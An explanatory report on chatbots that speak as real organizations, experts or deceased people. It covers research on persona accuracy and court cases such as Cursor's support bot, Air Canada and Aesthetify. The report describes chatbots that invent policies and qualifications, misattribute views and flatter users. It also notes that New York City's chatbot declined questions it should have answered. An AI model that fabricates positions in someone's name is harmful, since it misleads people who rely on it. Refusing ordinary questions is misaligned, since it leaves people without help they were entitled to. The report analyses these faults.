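# How language models should speak as real organizations, experts or deceased people

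## What does it mean for a chatbot to speak as a real person or organization?

A persona chatbot is a program that answers in the name, voice or role of someone other than the AI system. It runs on a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The represented party is whoever the chatbot speaks as, which may be a company, a public body, a living expert or a person who has died. Airlines and software firms use persona chatbots on their help desks, a British member of parliament has one that takes calls from constituents, and hobbyists have built ones that speak as Steve Jobs or as former colleagues and partners. The operator is whoever sets up the chatbot and writes its instructions. The operator may also be the represented party, as when a firm runs its own support bot, or may have no connection to it.

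In April 2025, some users of Cursor, an AI coding assistant from the start-up Anysphere, found that switching computers logged them out. They wrote to customer support and got an email back from "Sam". Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that Sam called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy. According to a Reddit post quoted by eWeek, the email described "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Anysphere had no such policy, and Sam was a chatbot. Users reported cancelling their subscriptions, and the co-founder Michael Truell eventually apologized on Reddit.

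A customer who gets that email from a real employee can reasonably conclude that someone at the company decided on the rule, that Sam looked it up, and that there is no bug fix to wait for. All of that was wrong here, and nothing in the email indicated this. A sentence in a represented party's name makes a claim about the world (how the subscription works) and a claim about the party (this is what Anysphere has decided). To check the claim about the party, the customer needs the record, meaning everything the party has demonstrably said, written or formally adopted, and most people who write to a help desk do so because they don't have it.

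### Four ways to build one

Language models can speak as a person or organization because they learn to predict text, and predicting text well requires simulating the people who appear in it, real and fictional. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* calls these simulated characters personas, and treats even the ordinary helpful assistant as one of them. Asking a model to speak as Darwin, or as Anysphere's support agent Sam, replaces the assistant with another persona. This gives the model no new information about Darwin or Anysphere, so the accuracy of its answers depends heavily on what the builder adds.

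The easiest way to make a chatbot speak as a real person or organization is with a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions that the model reads before the user's messages. This very reliably gives the model a name and a manner. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) wrote prompts giving a historical figure's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge, and the model stayed in character on every question about who it was. But unless the operator adds facts to the prompt, the model has only what it learned in training, which may include plenty about Darwin and almost nothing about a small firm's refund rules.

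In *InterviewSim*, Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026) measured how closely chatbots' replies match those of the people they speak as. They collected 23,536 interview transcripts from 1,000 public figures and held back the most recent fifth. For 100 of the figures, they asked chatbots the held-back questions and had three other language models grade the replies against the person's real answers. When the chatbots were told only to "speak as" the person, 7 to 20 percent of replies contradicted known facts about that person, depending on the grader. Adding a Wikipedia profile barely changed how closely the replies matched the real answers.

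Retrieval, in which the system searches a document store and gives the model relevant passages to base its answer on, did better. For each question, Li and colleagues fetched the 100 most similar exchanges from the person's earlier interviews, and contradictions fell to between 6 and 15 percent. Retrieval provides the party's actual words on subjects the party has addressed, but it can't supply a view the party never expressed.

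A chatbot can also imitate a person's manner. In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), the lead author served as the test subject. The system searched an archive of 434,085 chat messages for the 50 chunks closest to the current conversation, and added personality scores, notes on writing style and a short autobiography. Friends and colleagues then chatted with the system and the lead author side by side and had to pick the real one. They chose correctly in 13 of 20 rounds, which is indistinguishable from guessing in a sample that small. The test measures whether the manner is convincing, and gives little evidence about whether the opinions are right.

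Fine-tuning trains the model further on the person's own words, which changes its internal parameters. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a separate version of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, for each person, the match to the person's personality rose from 74.8 to 77.8 percent, but contradictions of the person also rose, from 14.7 to 16.6 percent. They conclude that fine-tuning captures how someone communicates but not what they know. The tuned versions also did better on multiple-choice questions about the person (79.0 against 74.4 percent), which complicates that conclusion, and a larger model might retain more. Still, Wellyanto and colleagues cite earlier work with a similar split, in which fine-tuning did better on everyday chat style and retrieval did better on opinions and preferences.

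The newest method is the skill, a format that Anthropic launched in October 2025 in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with reference documents and scripts, that an AI agent loads when a task matches the folder's description. According to Agent Skills, the format's site, the same folder works in any compatible product. Using a skill is mostly the same as prompting a model with attached files, but one person can write a skill describing somebody and any number of strangers can install it.

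*COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns a colleague's chat logs, emails and documents into a "skill" made up of two files, one for working methods and standards, the other for style and ways of interacting. Users can correct the skill with remarks like "he would not say that". By late May 2026 the tool's public gallery listed 215 skills. The blog survey *Distilling Persons into Agents* (2026) covers six projects of this kind, including a Steve Jobs skill that combines a handful of "mental models" with short sentences and extreme certainty. Such skills preserve personality quite well. In *When Agents Learn to Be You*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built skills from the simulated chat histories of 50 invented users and found that agents using them reproduced the users' communication styles as well as their personal details.

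A skill preserves a person's judgment less well, partly because it runs on whatever model the user has. *His Name, Their Judgment* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) studies online discussion of unofficial personas of Zhang Xuefeng, a Chinese education adviser who died in March 2026. One user got answers unlike those in the published demonstrations and attributed this partly to the underlying model. Another commenter said Zhang's useful knowledge lay in contacts and experience that might not be in a public archive. No method of building a persona chatbot captures what nobody recorded, or the adviser's ability to look at a new situation and change his mind.

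### Who can correct the chatbot

What happens after a wrong answer depends on whom the chatbot represents. An organization's position is whatever it formally adopts, so it can settle the matter with an announcement. Anysphere disowned Sam's rule, but it could have adopted the rule instead, and Sam's statement would have been true from then on.

Living experts can't make it true that they once held an opinion just by saying so, but they can object to what a chatbot says in their name if they hear about it. Someone who commissioned the chatbot can also test and correct it. Mark Sewards, a Labour MP, describes in PoliticsHome how he tested "AI Mark" before launch and quickly fixed it after journalists got it to produce a haiku with the wrong number of syllables. Another PoliticsHome article notes that the chatbot also explains Labour's official positions on some topics. It therefore speaks for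 both Sewards and his party, but Sewards has the final say only on his own views.

Dead people cannot disown or object to what a chatbot says in their name. Relatives and former colleagues can protest, sometimes with legal backing, but they are giving evidence about the person, and they may disagree with one another. Shi and DiFranzo describe someone who had fine-tuned a Zhang model and proposed to keep it current by collecting other people's experiences, rewriting them in Zhang's style and training on the result. New advice would then appear under Zhang's name, and nobody could say with authority whether he would have given it.

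### From quotation to fabrication

Statements made in a person's or organization's name can be sorted into four levels by how well the record supports them. For example, a Cursor customer might have asked, "Does my subscription limit me to one device?"

| Rung | What it is | An answer on that rung |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation | The party's own words, with their source and context | Co-founder Michael Truell called the email about a one-device rule an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". |
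| Faithful paraphrase | Different words, with nothing added to the content | No. The company says it has no such policy. |
| Marked inference | A guess at what the party would say, labelled as a guess | I can't find a published rule. My guess is that there is no limit and that the logouts are a fault. |
| Fabricated position | An invented opinion, policy or recommendation in the party's name | Yes. We allow one device per subscription, for security. |

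The quotation and the paraphrase became possible only after Truell had posted. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* summarizes his statement that no such policy exists. When the first emails came in, there was no statement to quote or paraphrase, so an honest chatbot could either offer an inference labeled as one or abstain, meaning decline to state a position and pass the question to a human.

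Misattribution means presenting any statement or view as the party's when the record does not support it. Fabricated positions and invented biographical details are both examples. The ladder ranks statements by how well the record supports them, not by whether they are true, so a fabricated position is still a misattribution if it happens to be correct, and a marked inference is not one just because it turns out to be wrong.

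In practice, the trouble will probably arise around the third rung, inference. The Jobs skill includes the maxim that "focus is saying no to 100 good ideas". Repeating it in other words is paraphrase. Telling a user to drop her second product because of it is inference, however much it sounds like Jobs, and that family of skills is meant to apply a person's framework to new problems in this way. If the chatbot doesn't label the inference as one, it becomes a fabricated position. Such a label is awkward in first-person mode, where the chatbot speaks as the party ("I would drop it"), but fairly natural in third-person mode, where it speaks about the party ("he might have dropped it, going by what he said of focus"). Zhou and colleagues ask for clearly marked inferences in their public-figure skills, and for lower confidence where the evidence is thin, though they add that their tool does not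 certify factual truth.

### Assertion and performance

Users often don't want to know what the person or organization really thinks, although the discussion so far assumes that they do. Someone who makes a sincere assertion presents a statement as true and invites the listener to rely on it. In a performance, the speaker and audience both understand that nobody is vouching for the words. For example, an actor who says on stage that he has poisoned the king is not confessing to a crime.

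The sentence "we allow one device per subscription" could appear in a short story about a software company, in a sketch mocking Cursor, or in an exercise where new support staff practice handling an angry customer. It would be as false there as it was in Sam's email, but nobody would rely on it, and it wouldn't be a lie because nobody would be asserting it. At the help desk, the customer asks a sincere question, wanting the true answer, and acts on the reply. It is harder to say whether Sam's reply was strictly a lie, since lying usually also requires the speaker to believe the opposite, and it isn't obvious what it means for a language model to believe something.

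Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether a model playing a historical figure represents that figure's false beliefs as true. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate whether it represents a statement as true. They applied these to claims that the figures would have believed and that we now know to be false, such as the existence of a luminiferous ether. Prompting changed what the model said but had little effect on what it represented as true. Even fine-tuning on in-character answers shifted the probes' estimates for these claims by only 0.05 on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and the model maintained the claims 14 percent of the time when challenged. A more thorough form of character training shifted the estimates by 0.12, and the model then maintained the claims 62 percent of the time. The researchers note that the probes may partly track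 something else, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

So a prompted model looks rather like an actor, but that doesn't help the customer, who never agreed to watch a performance. Whether a sentence works as an assertion depends on what the user can tell about the situation, and this can change halfway through a conversation. If a student arguing with "Darwin" stops to ask whether Darwin really wrote that, an answer in character becomes an assertion about a real man. Some AI companies include this distinction between performing and asserting in their honesty rules.

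### Three separate faults

People who object to persona chatbots often have different complaints. One is false content, where the chatbot states something untrue or attributes a view to the person or organization it speaks as that the record does not support. Another is false authority, where the user treats an answer as that party's own judgment or commitment, although the party exercised no judgment over it. The third is use of a name without permission. Real cases tend to mix these problems, but each can occur alone, and a remedy for one may not fix the others.

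The problem with Sam was almost entirely false content. Anysphere ran the chatbot on its own support desk, so customers were right to think they had reached an official channel. The human-sounding name did mislead people about who was writing, but the policy in the email would still have been made up if it had been signed "AI assistant".

AI Mark shows how false authority could arise without the other two. Sewards launched the chatbot himself. The Nightly reports that it made no missteps in several conversations with a *Washington Post* reporter, and that it replied that it had no such information in its knowledge base when asked about his constituents' most important issues. But it opens with "Hi, I'm AI Mark Sewards, Labour MP for Leeds South West and Morley". A constituent who gets an accurate answer about a local problem could easily mistake it for a personal promise from Sewards, who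 has not yet heard the question.

In one of the posts that Shi and DiFranzo collected, the use of a name without permission is almost the only problem. The poster recommends using an unofficial Zhang skill as a questioning aid before asking it to choose programs. The student starts with their budget, preferred region, unacceptable risks and plans for further study, then moves on to candidate options, missing information and points to verify, and finally checks official admissions sources. A student can follow this guide without believing anything false or thinking that Zhang has considered their case. Other people in the same discussions still wanted to know whether his family or his company had ever agreed to the skill.

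## Why do these chatbots state views the real party never held?

Users can ask a persona chatbot about anything, but the party it represents has said only a limited number of things. Even a public figure who has given hundreds of interviews has never discussed most subjects, and a young software firm may have only a few pages of policy. When the party has said nothing on a subject, the chatbot usually answers anyway, as Cursor's did, partly because of how people instruct it and partly because of what the language model already contains.

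### Staying in character means answering

A chatbot told to play someone has to produce replies that person might give, and "I can't say" is rarely the most convincing one. In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) told four models to play 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993, then asked them to name various US presidents. Without a role, the models always answered correctly. In character, they should have declined whenever the president took office after the figure's death. Llama 3.1 8B did so 18.7 percent of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 9.6 percent, and the other two under 3 percent. Llama often declined and then answered anyway. Asked for the 46th president, "Marie Curie" replied that she didn't know, but that she had asked her husband and he had told her it was Joe Biden.

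The prompt told the models to output only the answer, which left little room for a refusal. Bai and colleagues also accept that some users might want a simulated Curie who knows about current events. The models may also have partly failed to track who was dead. When the researchers asked about this directly, a model answered correctly 88.9 percent of the time in character and 100 percent of the time out of character.

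Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, later tested whether models fail to notice the limits of a character's knowledge or notice them and answer anyway. They had six models play 40 real and fictional characters. In one conversation, they asked whether the character knew of some person or modern concept. In another, they asked a factual question about that person or concept, with "I cannot answer that question" among the five options. GPT-5.5 correctly said the character lacked the knowledge 86.9 percent of the time but chose the "cannot answer" option only 45.2 percent of the time. For the older GPT-4o, the figures were 91.3 and 18.9 percent.

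These tests concern facts a character couldn't have known, which are easier to score than opinions the character never formed. But the same failure would produce invented opinions too. A model can say that the party has no view on a subject if asked whether it has one, and still make one up when a user simply asks what the party thinks. Developers may also be selecting for this failure when they choose the model that role-plays best. *FURINA* (2025), a role-play benchmark, reports a trade-off between how well models play their characters and how rarely they hallucinate.

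### Where the invented view comes from

Much of what these chatbots say comes from the model's default answer, the one it would give with no role. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of ordinary Americans by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, politics, money and reasoning. They ran 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, on both the people and the twins. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement between the twins' answers and the people's, the twins scored 0.748. The same model scored 0.734 with no personal information and 0.746 with only 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and political party.

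The 500 answers helped the model tell people apart only slightly. The correlation between twins and their humans averaged 0.20, where 1 would mean the twins tracked the differences between people perfectly. On average, a twin's answer was closer to the demographic stereotype (0.13 away on a scale of 0 to 1) than to the model's default (0.18), and furthest from the actual person (0.25). An earlier project that used two-hour interviews reported far better results. Peng and colleagues object that its data are not public and that its well-known survey questions may have been in the model's training data.

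Chatbots are probably least accurate when they speak as people with unusual traits, and few chatbots are built to portray an average person. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four older models people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as each person. The models were more accurate for people who scored near the middle of a trait than for those at the extremes, and more text did not reliably reduce the error.

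Politicians might seem an easier case, since they vote in public and models' training data includes text about them. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) had four open models play 710 members. For each of 47 major votes in 2024, the models were given anonymized speeches from the debate and then voted for or against, or abstained. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached a weighted F1 score of 0.793. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the votes of each kind a model finds with how often its predictions of that kind are right. About 77 percent of the real votes were in favor, so always guessing "for" would score 0.666.

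Most of the improvement over that guess came from party membership. In a further test, a smaller Llama model scored 0.681 when given only a politician's name, 0.722 when also given the national party, and 0.728 with the full profile. In the center-left and liberal groups, the best model usually got the group's line right, and most of its mistakes were on members who had voted against that line. So the simulation was weakest where a politician's own view differed from the party's, which is presumably what someone asking about the politician by name wants to know.

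The predictions were also less accurate for groups at the political edges. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a separate study of votes in the same parliament, likewise found centrist and liberal groups the easiest to predict. When Kreutner and colleagues removed the personas, the two larger models backed 43 of the 47 proposals, which put them closest to the center-left and liberal groups. The researchers take this as further evidence of a center-left lean. Because the parliament passes most proposals, a model that tended to approve anything would give similar results, so the researchers also rewrote the speeches to argue the opposite side. Simulated members from the far left and the right then changed their votes much more often than centrists did. Personas far from the model's default position seem to influence its answers less, although the rewritten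 speeches may have differed in style as well as stance.

A model's default views aren't always left of center. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested a range of models on 48 Swiss referendums, and Grok voted yes on three of them, rejecting progressive and conservative proposals at about the same rate. Still, models from different companies agreed with one another 92.3 percent of the time on a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire, more than politicians within a single party did (88.6 percent). An operator who switches models to get rid of these default views may well get similar ones.

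Operators can make this worse by having a model write the persona. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, generated about a million fictional Americans and had models vote as them in presidential elections. Personas built only from census data came closest to the real results. As models added details such as occupations, then political views and leisure preferences, then free-form life stories, the simulated vote moved left, until in one 2024 simulation every state went Democratic. The fictional voters also came to prefer greener cars, and to prefer *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Because these people were invented, the experiment doesn't show how far a profile of a real person would drift. But anyone who asks a model to expand a short file on a colleague is adding the model's guesses to the file, and the chatbot will then treat them as facts.

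The user's opinions can also shape the views a chatbot states. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on ten political topics and found that their stated positions shifted with the user's terminology, the premises of the question and the user's declared ideology. A persona chatbot with no record of the real person's views would probably shift in a similar way, so two users could get opposite accounts of what the same person thinks.

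A character's personality can also affect which views the chatbot states. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) tested 13 small models with 275 personas and thousands of opinions to react to. In nine of the models, more agreeable personas were more sycophantic, meaning they more often endorsed whatever the user had said. A chatbot playing a warm, accommodating expert may therefore represent that expert less accurately than one playing a blunt expert.

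Most models, however, were less sycophantic in character than as plain assistants. Llama 3.1 8B's rate of agreement with users fell from 36 percent to an average of 5 percent in character. In the largest model tested, with 20 billion parameters, agreeable personas were somewhat less sycophantic, so the link between agreeableness and sycophancy may not hold for the much larger models behind commercial products.

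### What the model treats as true while it plays a part

Sturgeon and colleagues found that a model can state a historical figure's errors without representing them internally as true. They tested 15 main personas, ten historical figures and five generic types from particular periods, on Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Qwen 3 8B. To detect what a model represented as true, they used probes, which are simple formulas fitted to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity as it read 800 of each.

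In one behavioral test, they inserted one of the persona's outdated claims into the conversation as if the model had said it, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim, to see whether the model would reason from it. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with character training, in which a model learns first from a written account of the character's worldview and then from self-descriptions in the character's voice.

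| Model and training | Shift in probe score (0 = false, 1 = true) | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Qwen, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.04 | 17.3% | 26.4% |
| Llama, character training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Qwen, character training | 0.09 | 41.6% | 53.8% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the models mostly backed down, often while staying in character. A model playing Darwin, for example, might withdraw a claim and keep speaking as Darwin. Pressure alone doesn't explain this, because the same Llama model defended claims that were true, and that the persona would have accepted, 64.9 percent of the time. Character training had a stronger effect, and also made Llama deny modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the untrained model did. So role-play usually leaves a model's own representation of what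 is true intact, but sufficiently thorough training can start to change it.

The probe concerns whether the luminiferous ether exists, so it doesn't show that the model knows when it is misrepresenting Darwin. A model can be right about the ether and wrong about what Darwin thought of it. The experiment also doesn't check Darwin's opinions against his writings. Another language model wrote the period claims, as things the figure or their contemporaries would likely have believed. Fine-tuned Llama defended these claims far more often than falsehoods on the same topics that the persona would have rejected (0.5 percent), so it has some sense of which errors belong to whom, but that could come from knowing the period rather than the person. General knowledge also can't answer many questions about a real party, such as whether Anysphere limits its customers to one device.

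A model's modern knowledge also tends to show in what it writes as someone from the past. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books of 1905 to 1914. A program trained to estimate when prose was written placed most of the results in the twenty-first century, and giving GPT-4o 20 examples of period writing instead of one didn't help. Fine-tuning corrected the estimated dates. The team then chose topics that people understood differently at the time, such as beriberi, which many blamed on a fungus, and asked experts to pick the authentic answer from four. The experts chose the real passage 56 percent of the time, the fine-tuned model's 30 percent and GPT-4o's 10 percent. Some of the untuned models' answers were recognizable because they remarked that something was not yet known in 1914.

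The more drastic solution is to train a model only on old text. The same researchers did this with books from 1880 to 1914, and the model matched period style well but was much less coherent than GPT-4o. Some later text can still end up in the training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) traces some of these errors to library catalogs, which may date a journal by the year it began, so later volumes are included by mistake. It adds that modern social values could also enter the model and would be hard to detect.

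### Would better models solve the problem?

Many of these results come from small or old models, and newer ones do much better on some of the same tasks. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) scored models on writing passages that fit a given speaker and year between 1831 and 1930. GPT-4o scored 26.0 out of 100 and GPT-5.6 scored 71.7, while authentic passages average 90. The best models now also match the style of a target year to within a few years. The remaining faults are closer to caricature, such as too many thees and thous and women who are too pious. Models can often spot these faults when they compare their own work with authentic passages, which suggests the faults are fixable.

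Models have made similar progress at withholding what their character could not know. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested this by putting information in the prompt that the character could not have heard or understood. Eleven open models revealed it in most of their replies, while five of six proprietary models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, rarely did. Some of this good behavior was fragile, since rearranging the prompt raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's leak rate from zero to 21 percent. Greater size alone did not prevent leaks either. Within one family of small open models, the leak rate rose from 14 percent in the smallest to 83 percent in a larger one, perhaps because a model has to understand the information before it can reveal it.

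Each of these errors has a right answer somewhere, which a model can reach by knowing more or by using what it has more carefully. Questions with no recorded answer are harder. *Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026) comes close to isolating this difficulty. The researchers asked three 2026 models, in third-person mode, where German and Dutch parties stood on various issues, and controlled what passage, if any, each model was given. For Germany, the models averaged 97 percent on a combined score for faithfulness, impartiality and appropriate confidence when the passage was clear. The average stayed within a point of that even when the researchers swapped in an opposing party's position, so the models mostly followed the passage rather than what they had already learned about the party. It fell to 86 percent when the passage was missing, 85 percent when it was vague and 80 percent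 when two passages conflicted. Peters and colleagues attribute part of the problem to what the models already associated with each party.

Sometimes a passage is missing only because the search failed to find it, and better retrieval can fix that. In other cases nobody ever wrote the passage. For example, a scholar who died in 1990 left no opinion on a law passed in 2020. Where the party's statements conflict, a better model can describe the conflict more accurately, but it can't determine which side the party would take today. People also hold views they have never recorded. Peng and colleagues' participants had answers to the new questions, but their digital twins couldn't recover them from 500 earlier answers. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro didn't improve the results.

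Prediction may keep improving, and a chatbot that guesses unrecorded views correctly 95 percent of the time may be worth having. Simulations are already fairly good at predicting party-line votes. But the 95 percent could only be measured on questions the party eventually answered, and it might not hold for questions the party never answers. Even correct guesses would still need to be labeled as guesses, and better writing makes an unlabeled guess harder to catch. Kreutner and colleagues found that their models produced plausible arguments for votes using real details of a politician's life, even for positions the politician had not taken.

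A better model could recognize where the record ends and stop there, but this ability doesn't obviously come with greater knowledge. In the test by Han and colleagues, the small open model Qwen3-8B abstained 59.5 percent of the time, more often than GPT-5.5, even though it was worse at recognizing what its characters couldn't know.

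## What happens when a chatbot speaks for a company, a public body or a party?

### The bereavement fare

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website. Air Canada offers reduced fares to people who travel because of a death in the immediate family. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, quotes the website's chatbot as saying that customers who "have already travelled" could get the reduced rate by filling in a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same reply linked to the actual policy page, which ruled out claims after travel.

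Moffatt booked flights both ways at full price, applied for the discount within a week and then spent months emailing the airline. In February 2023 Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat. An Air Canada representative admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused the refund, though it says it offered a $200 coupon.

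Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". In his view, the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

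Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements. The company must owe the customer a duty of care, its statement must be untrue or misleading, it must have made the statement negligently, the customer must have reasonably relied on it, and this must have caused a loss. Reasonable reliance was the easiest element to dispute, since the correct rule was one click away. But Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another, or know which part to believe.

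Rivers awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, the difference between the fares paid and the bereavement fares. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. The damages roughly matched what the chatbot had promised, but Rivers awarded them because Moffatt had relied on a false statement. He did not hold that the promise had become Air Canada's policy, and the written rule still applied to everyone else.

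### Later rulings

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, reached a similar result in May 2026. Aesthetify, a cosmetic-treatment company, is run by two doctors who appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. When a user asked the company's website chatbot whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, it said yes. When asked further questions, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and in "aesthetic treatments", titles that do not exist. Each answer ended with an offer to book an appointment. Neither doctor had completed any specialist training. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued and has published the judgment.

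Aesthetify said that the chatbot worked autonomously, and that the contractor who built it had used only the company's own web pages and FAQs, which made no such claim about the two men. The court held that the answers were the company's own commercial conduct anyway. Aesthetify had chosen to use the chatbot and could set limits on it. It had shown as much after the complaint, when it easily stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a filter on the German word for a medical specialist. The court added that the company should have expected prospective patients to ask about qualifications, and should have dealt with this before launch. (The filter may also block true answers, since the company had advertised that some of its other doctors were specialists.)

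The company also argued that nobody would be misled, because people know that AI makes mistakes. The judges replied that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted it. They cited no evidence for the first point, but the second is hard to rebut. They did not decide whether a company is also responsible when a user's leading question produces a false answer. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment was not final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

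DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may effectively be making companies strictly liable for what their website chatbots say, however careful the companies were. That goes a little further than *Moffatt*, where Air Canada was liable because it had not taken reasonable care. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and a company that could show it had tested bereavement questions might do better. DLA Piper knew of no similar US ruling as of June 2026, but a 2025 California law already blocks part of Air Canada's argument by barring defendants from claiming that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

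A Chinese court reached the opposite result. A user named Liang asked a general-purpose AI app about university admissions, and it invented a campus. When Liang objected, the app insisted it was right, said it would pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the claim in December 2025 because an AI can't form a legally binding intention, the app was not the provider's agent, representative or messenger, and there was no evidence that the provider had used it to convey a promise to pay. The court also found that Liang could not reasonably rely on the promise, because the output of generative AI is uncertain. Gowling WLG notes that neither side appealed.

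Much of the difference comes from what each chatbot was for. Aesthetify's chatbot answered questions about the company on its website and tried to book appointments. The Chinese app took questions on every subject, and the court thought checking all its answers was not technically feasible. An airline, by contrast, can check what its chatbot says about fares. Still, the German and Chinese courts disagree about how far people may trust a chatbot's answers, and it isn't clear how the Hangzhou court would treat a shop's support bot that promised a refund.

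### New York City's chatbot and Cursor's

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in fall 2023. Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it in early 2024, and The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts what they found. The chatbot said employers could take a cut of workers' tips, landlords could turn away tenants with federal housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. According to Quartz, the city has banned discrimination against tenants on rental assistance since 2008, with some exceptions. Reporters found the errors by testing the chatbot, so nobody knows how many business owners acted on such advice.

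Anysphere could have adopted Sam's rule as its policy, but New York's technology office, which ran the city's chatbot, had no power to make it legal for shops to refuse cash. Public bodies' chatbots often report rules that the office running them cannot change, so a shopkeeper who follows a wrong answer may be breaking the law.

The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reported that Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged problems but kept the chatbot online, arguing that it needed real-world use to improve. The city added a notice advising people to "not use its responses as legal or professional advice", even though the chatbot's purpose was to explain the city's rules to businesses.

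The problems continued into 2025. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes how auditors asked the chatbot about business trash disposal and were told it had no information. When they asked again, they got a detailed answer. The technology office claimed that over 95 percent of responses were accurate. The auditors recalculated the rate using the number of questions people had asked and got between 84.8 and 92.7 percent for August 2025. Of the 70 users who rated answers that July and August, 50 were dissatisfied, though dissatisfied users may be more likely to leave ratings.

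By then the chatbot also declined too many questions. The city seems to have limited the topics it would discuss, and in the office's own review, it failed to answer 23 of 48 questions that it should have answered. It could not, for example, tell people who the mayor was. The next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by February 4, 2026.

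Anysphere corrected Sam's invented policy much faster, but not fast enough to stop customers from leaving. CX Today's *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* reports that the company took three hours to reply to the Reddit thread where users were announcing their cancellations. Its representative said that they were free to use Cursor on several machines. He added that the company had recently changed its login sessions to make them more secure, and was checking whether this had caused the logouts. Sam's explanation was therefore close to the truth, but nobody had decided to limit customers to one device. By calling the logouts intended, Sam also gave customers a reason not to report what Slashdot says was a bug.

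### When nobody authorized the chatbot

In all these cases, the organization ran the chatbot that spoke for it. But anyone can ask a general-purpose chatbot to answer as a ministry, a charity or a political party. The organization then can't choose the documents the chatbot uses or read its answers, and it usually won't learn that the conversation took place. Some AI companies' rules restrict impersonating organizations, but these rules don't make the answers more accurate.

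Political parties are the easiest organizations to test chatbots on, because many of them answer the same questionnaire before an election, and a chatbot's output can be checked against their answers. Germany's questionnaire, from the online voting guide Wahl-O-Mat, had 38 statements in 2025. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025) compared the parties' answers with the positions that two chatbots built to inform voters attributed to them. Wahl.Chat deviated from the party's stated position in 25 percent of cases and WAHLWEISE in 54 percent.

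These error rates are high for tools that are supposed to provide objective information, but some of the deviations may not be pure inventions. Wahl-O-Mat published its statements on February 6, 2025, and the researchers finished testing both chatbots within a week, so the chatbots may not have had the parties' answers yet and may have relied on older documents that barely covered the point. Peters and colleagues found that newer models follow a clear passage well but do worse when two passages conflict. One fault they looked for in such cases is "false synthesis", where a model blends two statements into a compromise. Only the party can agree to a compromise, even when one looks like a sensible way to resolve the conflict.

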